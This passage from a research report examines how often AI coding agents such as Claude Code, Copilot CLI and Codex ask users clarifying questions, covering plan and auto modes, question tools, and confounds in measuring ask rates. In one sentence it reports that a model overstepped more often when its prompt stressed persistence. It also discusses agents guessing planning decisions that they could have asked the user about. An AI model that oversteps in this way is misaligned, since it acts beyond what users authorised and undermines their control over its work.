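A third possibility is that experienced people give better instructions, which makes questions less necessary and delegation safer. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Claude rated how well each user seemed to understand the task, on a five-level scale from novice to expert. Task expertise differs from experience with Claude Code, since an accountant who has never programmed can be an expert on the rules a script must enforce.

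Claude typically took about five actions after a novice's prompt and about 12 after an expert's, a difference of 140%. After adjusting for factors such as the type and value of the work, the user's occupation and the model family, Anthropic found that each step up the expertise scale added 9% to the number of actions. The four steps from novice to expert would therefore add about 41%, so most of the original gap seems to come from differences in the work and in who was doing it.

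Even the remaining 41% isn't clear evidence that experts want fewer questions. The ratings depend partly on how precisely users phrase their directions, so experts may get more work out of each prompt simply because their prompts leave Claude less to ask about.

The study also estimates that users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, while Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to carry them out. Leaving decisions about execution to Claude is ordinary delegation. The cutoff for inactive customers is a planning decision, though, so some of the about 30% of planning decisions that Claude made could be guesses about things it should have asked. Others could be choices that the user was glad to leave to Claude. The study does not count clarifying questions, so its data cannot distinguish between these cases.

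Novices may lose the most when Claude doesn't ask clarifying questions. Anthropic could verify success, for instance through passing tests, in 15% of their sessions, compared with 28–33% for users rated intermediate or higher. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without any code 19% of the time, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. Better questions might draw out details that an expert would have included, but novices may also struggle to answer them.

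#### Separating demand from training

Anthropic's usage data could help separate the effect of training from that of user demand, because a new release changes the model for everyone who adopts it, while users gain experience individually. If Claude suddenly asked new users fewer questions after a release, on similar tasks and with the same system prompt, growing trust would be an unlikely explanation, since those users would have had no time to develop it. If the rate of questions held steady at each release but fell when individual users switched to auto-approval, delegation would be the more likely cause.

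Even then, users might have switched to auto-approval because Claude was already asking them so few questions. To rule that out, Anthropic could turn auto-approval on for a random half of new users, only on low-risk projects, and compare how many clarifying questions Claude asked each half.

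## Question tools and plan approval in coding products

How often a coding agent asks questions depends partly on the product built around the model, so the rate can change without any retraining. Between October 2025 and early 2026, Anthropic, GitHub and OpenAI each gave their coding agents a dedicated way to ask the user questions, mainly while planning a task. Anthropic later changed Claude Code's default to a mode that discourages questions.

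### How Claude Code asks

Claude Code had a plan mode by June 2025. In this mode, Claude reads files, runs commands to explore the project and writes a plan, but normally cannot edit the source code until the user approves. Anthropic added the question tool in October 2025 and announced in the same release notes that Claude would ask questions more often in plan mode.

Claude could already ask users questions in plain text, but Anthropic's *Seeing like an agent* (2026) reports that these took too long to answer. Anthropic tried three designs. The first attached questions to the finished plan, which confused Claude, partly because the answers might contradict the plan. The second had Claude write its questions in a fixed text format that the software could turn into a form, but Claude added sentences, dropped options or abandoned the format. The third was a separate tool that Claude can call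 at any time, and its prompts encourage this particularly in plan mode.

Anthropic's developer guide *Handle approvals and user input* says that Claude asks the user a question when a task has several valid approaches and it needs direction, such as which database to use for a new project. The user sees one to four multiple-choice questions with two to four options each, and an application can add a box for a different answer. Work stops until the user replies. Subagents, the helpers that Claude starts for parts of a job, cannot use the question tool.

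Since December 2025, the tool has also been able to label one option as recommended and list it first. In the export example, Claude might offer cutoffs of 30, 90 and 180 days and recommend 90. A user who accepts the recommendation without thinking has only approved Claude's guess.

The tool also affects how researchers count questions. Requests for permission reach an application through the same channel as clarifying questions, so counting every pause would mix the two. The number of calls to the question tool would have risen from zero in October 2025 even if Claude had only moved its existing questions from plain text to the tool.

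### Copilot and Codex

GitHub added a plan mode to Copilot CLI, its command-line coding agent, in January 2026. In this mode, Copilot analyses the request, asks about scope and requirements through an ask-user tool, and builds a structured plan before writing any code. It also uses the tool to confirm its assumptions and ask the user about design decisions. GitHub (2026) calls plan mode one of its users' most requested features. This is some evidence that users don't simply dislike being asked questions, although they may have wanted the plan more than the questions.

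OpenAI's developers added code to enable plan mode in Codex on 1 February 2026, according to *Commit graph*, OpenAI's log of changes to the software. Users may have received it later. Another logged change reduced the visible modes to Plan and Default and kept the question tool available only in Plan. The software rejects calls to the tool in Default mode, though the agent could presumably still end its turn with a question in plain text. OpenAI later updated the Codex app to notify users when the agent asks a question in plan mode.

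Codex's requests for permission follow different rules. In OpenAI's documented "Auto" preset, Codex reads files, edits them and runs commands in the working directory on its own, but asks before editing files elsewhere or running commands that need the network. In Default mode, it could therefore ask a user to approve a download but would not use the question tool to ask about a missing cutoff for inactive customers. A low count of questions from that tool outside Plan mode would not be evidence of how OpenAI trained the model.

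### Modes that discourage questions

Claude Code's modes also treat permission and questions separately. The table shows the main differences as of November 2026, based on documentation by Anthropic.

| Mode | Requests for permission | Clarifying questions |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Before most edits, commands and network access | Available |
| Plan | User approves the plan before Claude edits the source | Encouraged |
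| Auto | A second model reviews actions instead of the user | Discouraged, unless the user's prompt relies on them |
| Bypass permissions | Almost none | Still reach the user |
| Don't ask | Denied automatically | Denied automatically |

The last mode is for automated jobs where nobody is present to answer. In November 2026, Anthropic also added a setting for ordinary terminal sessions that lets the agent continue by denying any action that would otherwise wait for the user's permission.

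Auto mode affects far more users. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), it began as a research preview in March 2026 and became available to everyone in July. Most interactive sessions later came to start in auto mode. A second model blocks actions such as mass deletions in cloud storage. Anthropic says auto mode also "nudges Claude to keep working" without stopping for clarifying questions. According to release notes republished by CometixSpace, which maintains a modified copy of Claude Code, auto mode stopped suppressing the question tool in cases where the user explicitly relied on it.

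A user who turns on auto mode only to avoid permission requests will therefore also get fewer clarifying questions. Anthropic documents that questions still reach the user in bypass mode, but that mode also turns off the safety checks. The randomised trial of auto-approval suggested above would have to leave out auto mode's instruction to keep working, because otherwise its results would combine the effects of the instruction and of delegation.

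When Claude presents a plan, the user can accept it and continue in auto mode, accept it but review each edit, or keep planning. With the first option, Anthropic's instructions encourage Claude to ask questions before approval and discourage questions afterwards. This suits tasks where the user hasn't stated the goal, since Gulati and colleagues found that agents need that information early. It is less suitable for gaps that appear only during the work, such as when Claude discovers halfway through the export that some customers have suspended accounts.

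#### Questions that stop waiting

In mid-2026, Anthropic tried letting Claude continue if the user left a question unanswered. Thariq Shihipar, who built the question tool, explained that users had complained that questions unexpectedly blocked long jobs. One user described leaving Claude to work for hours and returning to find it had stopped early on to ask a question.

Other users objected to the change, which Anthropic had left out of its release notes. In early July, Anthropic made the timeout optional and turned it off by default. Shihipar apologised for the rollout and wrote that he had not really intended the tool to be a "safety gate", although some users had come to treat it as one. A commenter in the same discussion claimed that Codex has a 60-second timeout that users cannot turn off, but this is unconfirmed.

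A question that times out still counts towards the ask rate, but the agent has to guess anyway. Studies of these products would therefore need to record whether the user answered.

### Why the system prompt is a confound

A system prompt, the instructions a product gives the model before the user's request, can affect how often the model asks clarifying questions. If the prompt changes along with the training, a change in how often the model asks may not be due to the training. The Ambig-SWE results show how strong the prompt's effect can be.

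The Claude Code release that added Claude Opus 4.8 also gave that model a shorter system prompt by default, while Opus 4.7 and earlier kept the old one, according to the notes in Anthropic's *Compare Versions*. In the same release, Anthropic told users that Claude would now reserve multiple-choice questions for "decisions it genuinely cannot make itself". If a user noticed fewer questions after switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, the cause could be the new model's training, the shorter prompt or the new policy on questions. Running both models in the same version of Claude Code would not separate these causes, because they would still receive different prompts by default.

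The default mode can differ between models too. Auto mode does not support older models such as Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, so Anthropic starts their sessions in Manual mode. At default settings, a newer model could therefore ask fewer questions than Opus 4.5 because only the newer model was instructed to keep working.

A prompt can also hide a real effect of training. Suppose a company notices that its new model asks too rarely and adds an instruction to compensate. These hypothetical ask rates are for the same incomplete tasks:

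| Model | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 30% | 50% |
| New model | 10% | 30% |

Training reduced the ask rate by 20 percentage points under either prompt, but the rate in the product's logs would be 30% both before and after the update. The flat rate of clarification in *SWE-chat* is therefore weak evidence that training had no effect. Its logs cover January to September 2026, which includes the launch of auto mode and the release of Opus 4.8.

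Researchers would need to test both models with both prompts to separate the two effects. Measuring the effect of auto mode alone is simpler, because they could run one model on the same tasks with the mode on and off. By the sample-size formula given earlier, they would need about 250 turns per mode to detect a halving of the ask rate if Claude started at the 16.4% reported for complex tasks, and about 1,530 if it started at the 3% found in public projects. Turns in the same session are not independent, so the required numbers would be higher.

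Swapping prompts wouldn't fully separate the effect of the prompt from the effect of training if a developer had trained the model with the product's own prompts. The model might then have learned to ask questions when the prompt includes plan mode instructions and to keep working otherwise. Changing the prompt would change the ask rate, but only because of that training. The same uncertainty applies to OpenAI's suggestion that GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped more often when the system prompt emphasised persistence.

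### Questions, required questions and approved plans

An agent that seems to consult the user about the export task could be doing any of these things:

- **Asking unprompted:** With no instruction about questions, the agent asks how many days make a customer inactive.
- **Asking because of the mode:** The agent asks about the cutoff in plan mode, where its instructions encourage questions.
- **Presenting a plan:** The agent chooses 90 days, writes a plan and gets the user's approval without asking anything.

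Only unprompted questions show what the model does by default. When it asks questions in plan mode, it shows that it can notice missing information if encouraged to look, as in the experiments that invited agents to ask. A request for plan approval is a request for permission, so it doesn't count towards the ask rate, although the broader measure in *AM-Bench* would include it.

Approval can still correct a wrong guess if the plan states the assumption and the user notices it. A plan that includes "exclude customers with no orders in the last 90 days" gives the user something to correct, whereas "exclude inactive customers" does not. If a share *w* of guesses are wrong, *v* is the chance that the plan states the guess, and *r* is the chance that the user notices a stated mistake, then the share of guesses that remain wrong after approval is:

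*w* × (1 − *v* × *r*)

If 40% of guesses are wrong and *v* and *r* are both 50%, plan approval reduces the share of wrong guesses only to 30%. Asking the user directly about the cutoff could prevent nearly all of these mistakes, if the user knows the answer. Plan approval may also become less effective if users start approving plans as automatically as they approve individual actions.

#### Training and measured effects

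Anthropic says in its study of agent autonomy that it trains Claude to ask about ambiguous tasks, but its account of the question tool describes only changes to the tool and its prompts. The account also mentions that Claude "seemed to like calling this tool". Earlier training could explain this, but so could the tool being easier to use than the fixed text format.

Anthropic doesn't report how often Claude asked questions or succeeded at tasks before and after it introduced the tool. Its October 2025 release note doesn't specify how much more often Claude would ask questions in plan mode. The closest figures in the research described earlier come from King and Flanigan's experimental agents, which resolved more issues when instructed to settle ambiguity with the user. Those instructions resemble a plan mode that encourages questions, but the result doesn't measure plan mode's effect in any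 of these products.

### Whether companies have reversed course

The new features don't establish a reversal in training, because they don't show that companies trained their models out of asking questions or that they later trained them to ask again. Anthropic's decision to make Claude ask more often in plan mode suggests it thought Claude had been asking too little there. This fits the claim that agents ask too few questions, but it doesn't identify the cause.

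The changes haven't all gone in one direction either:

| Date | Change | Likely effect on questions |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Code adds its question tool | More, especially in plan mode |
| January–February 2026 | Copilot CLI and Codex add plan modes | More during planning |
| March 2026 | Claude Code previews auto mode | Fewer |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Code reserves multiple-choice questions for decisions Claude cannot make | Fewer |
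| After July 2026 | Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code | Fewer |

These changes seem intended more to concentrate questions at the start of a task than to bring back asking in general. Codex fits this pattern because it restricts its question tool to Plan mode.

Anthropic reserved multiple-choice questions because Claude had been asking when it already had enough context to proceed. This is the better-guessing explanation, and the development of Claude Code gives it some support. Early internal versions selected excerpts from the project and gave them to Claude. Anthropic later gave Claude a search tool, and over about a year Claude became able to search several layers of files for the context it needed.

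But an instruction to ask less can also remove useful questions, as describing the user as busy did in *LHAW*. Anthropic could test whether the policy introduced with Opus 4.8 had the same effect by running that model with and without the policy on tasks like those in *iPrefBench*, where only the user knows some of the missing details.
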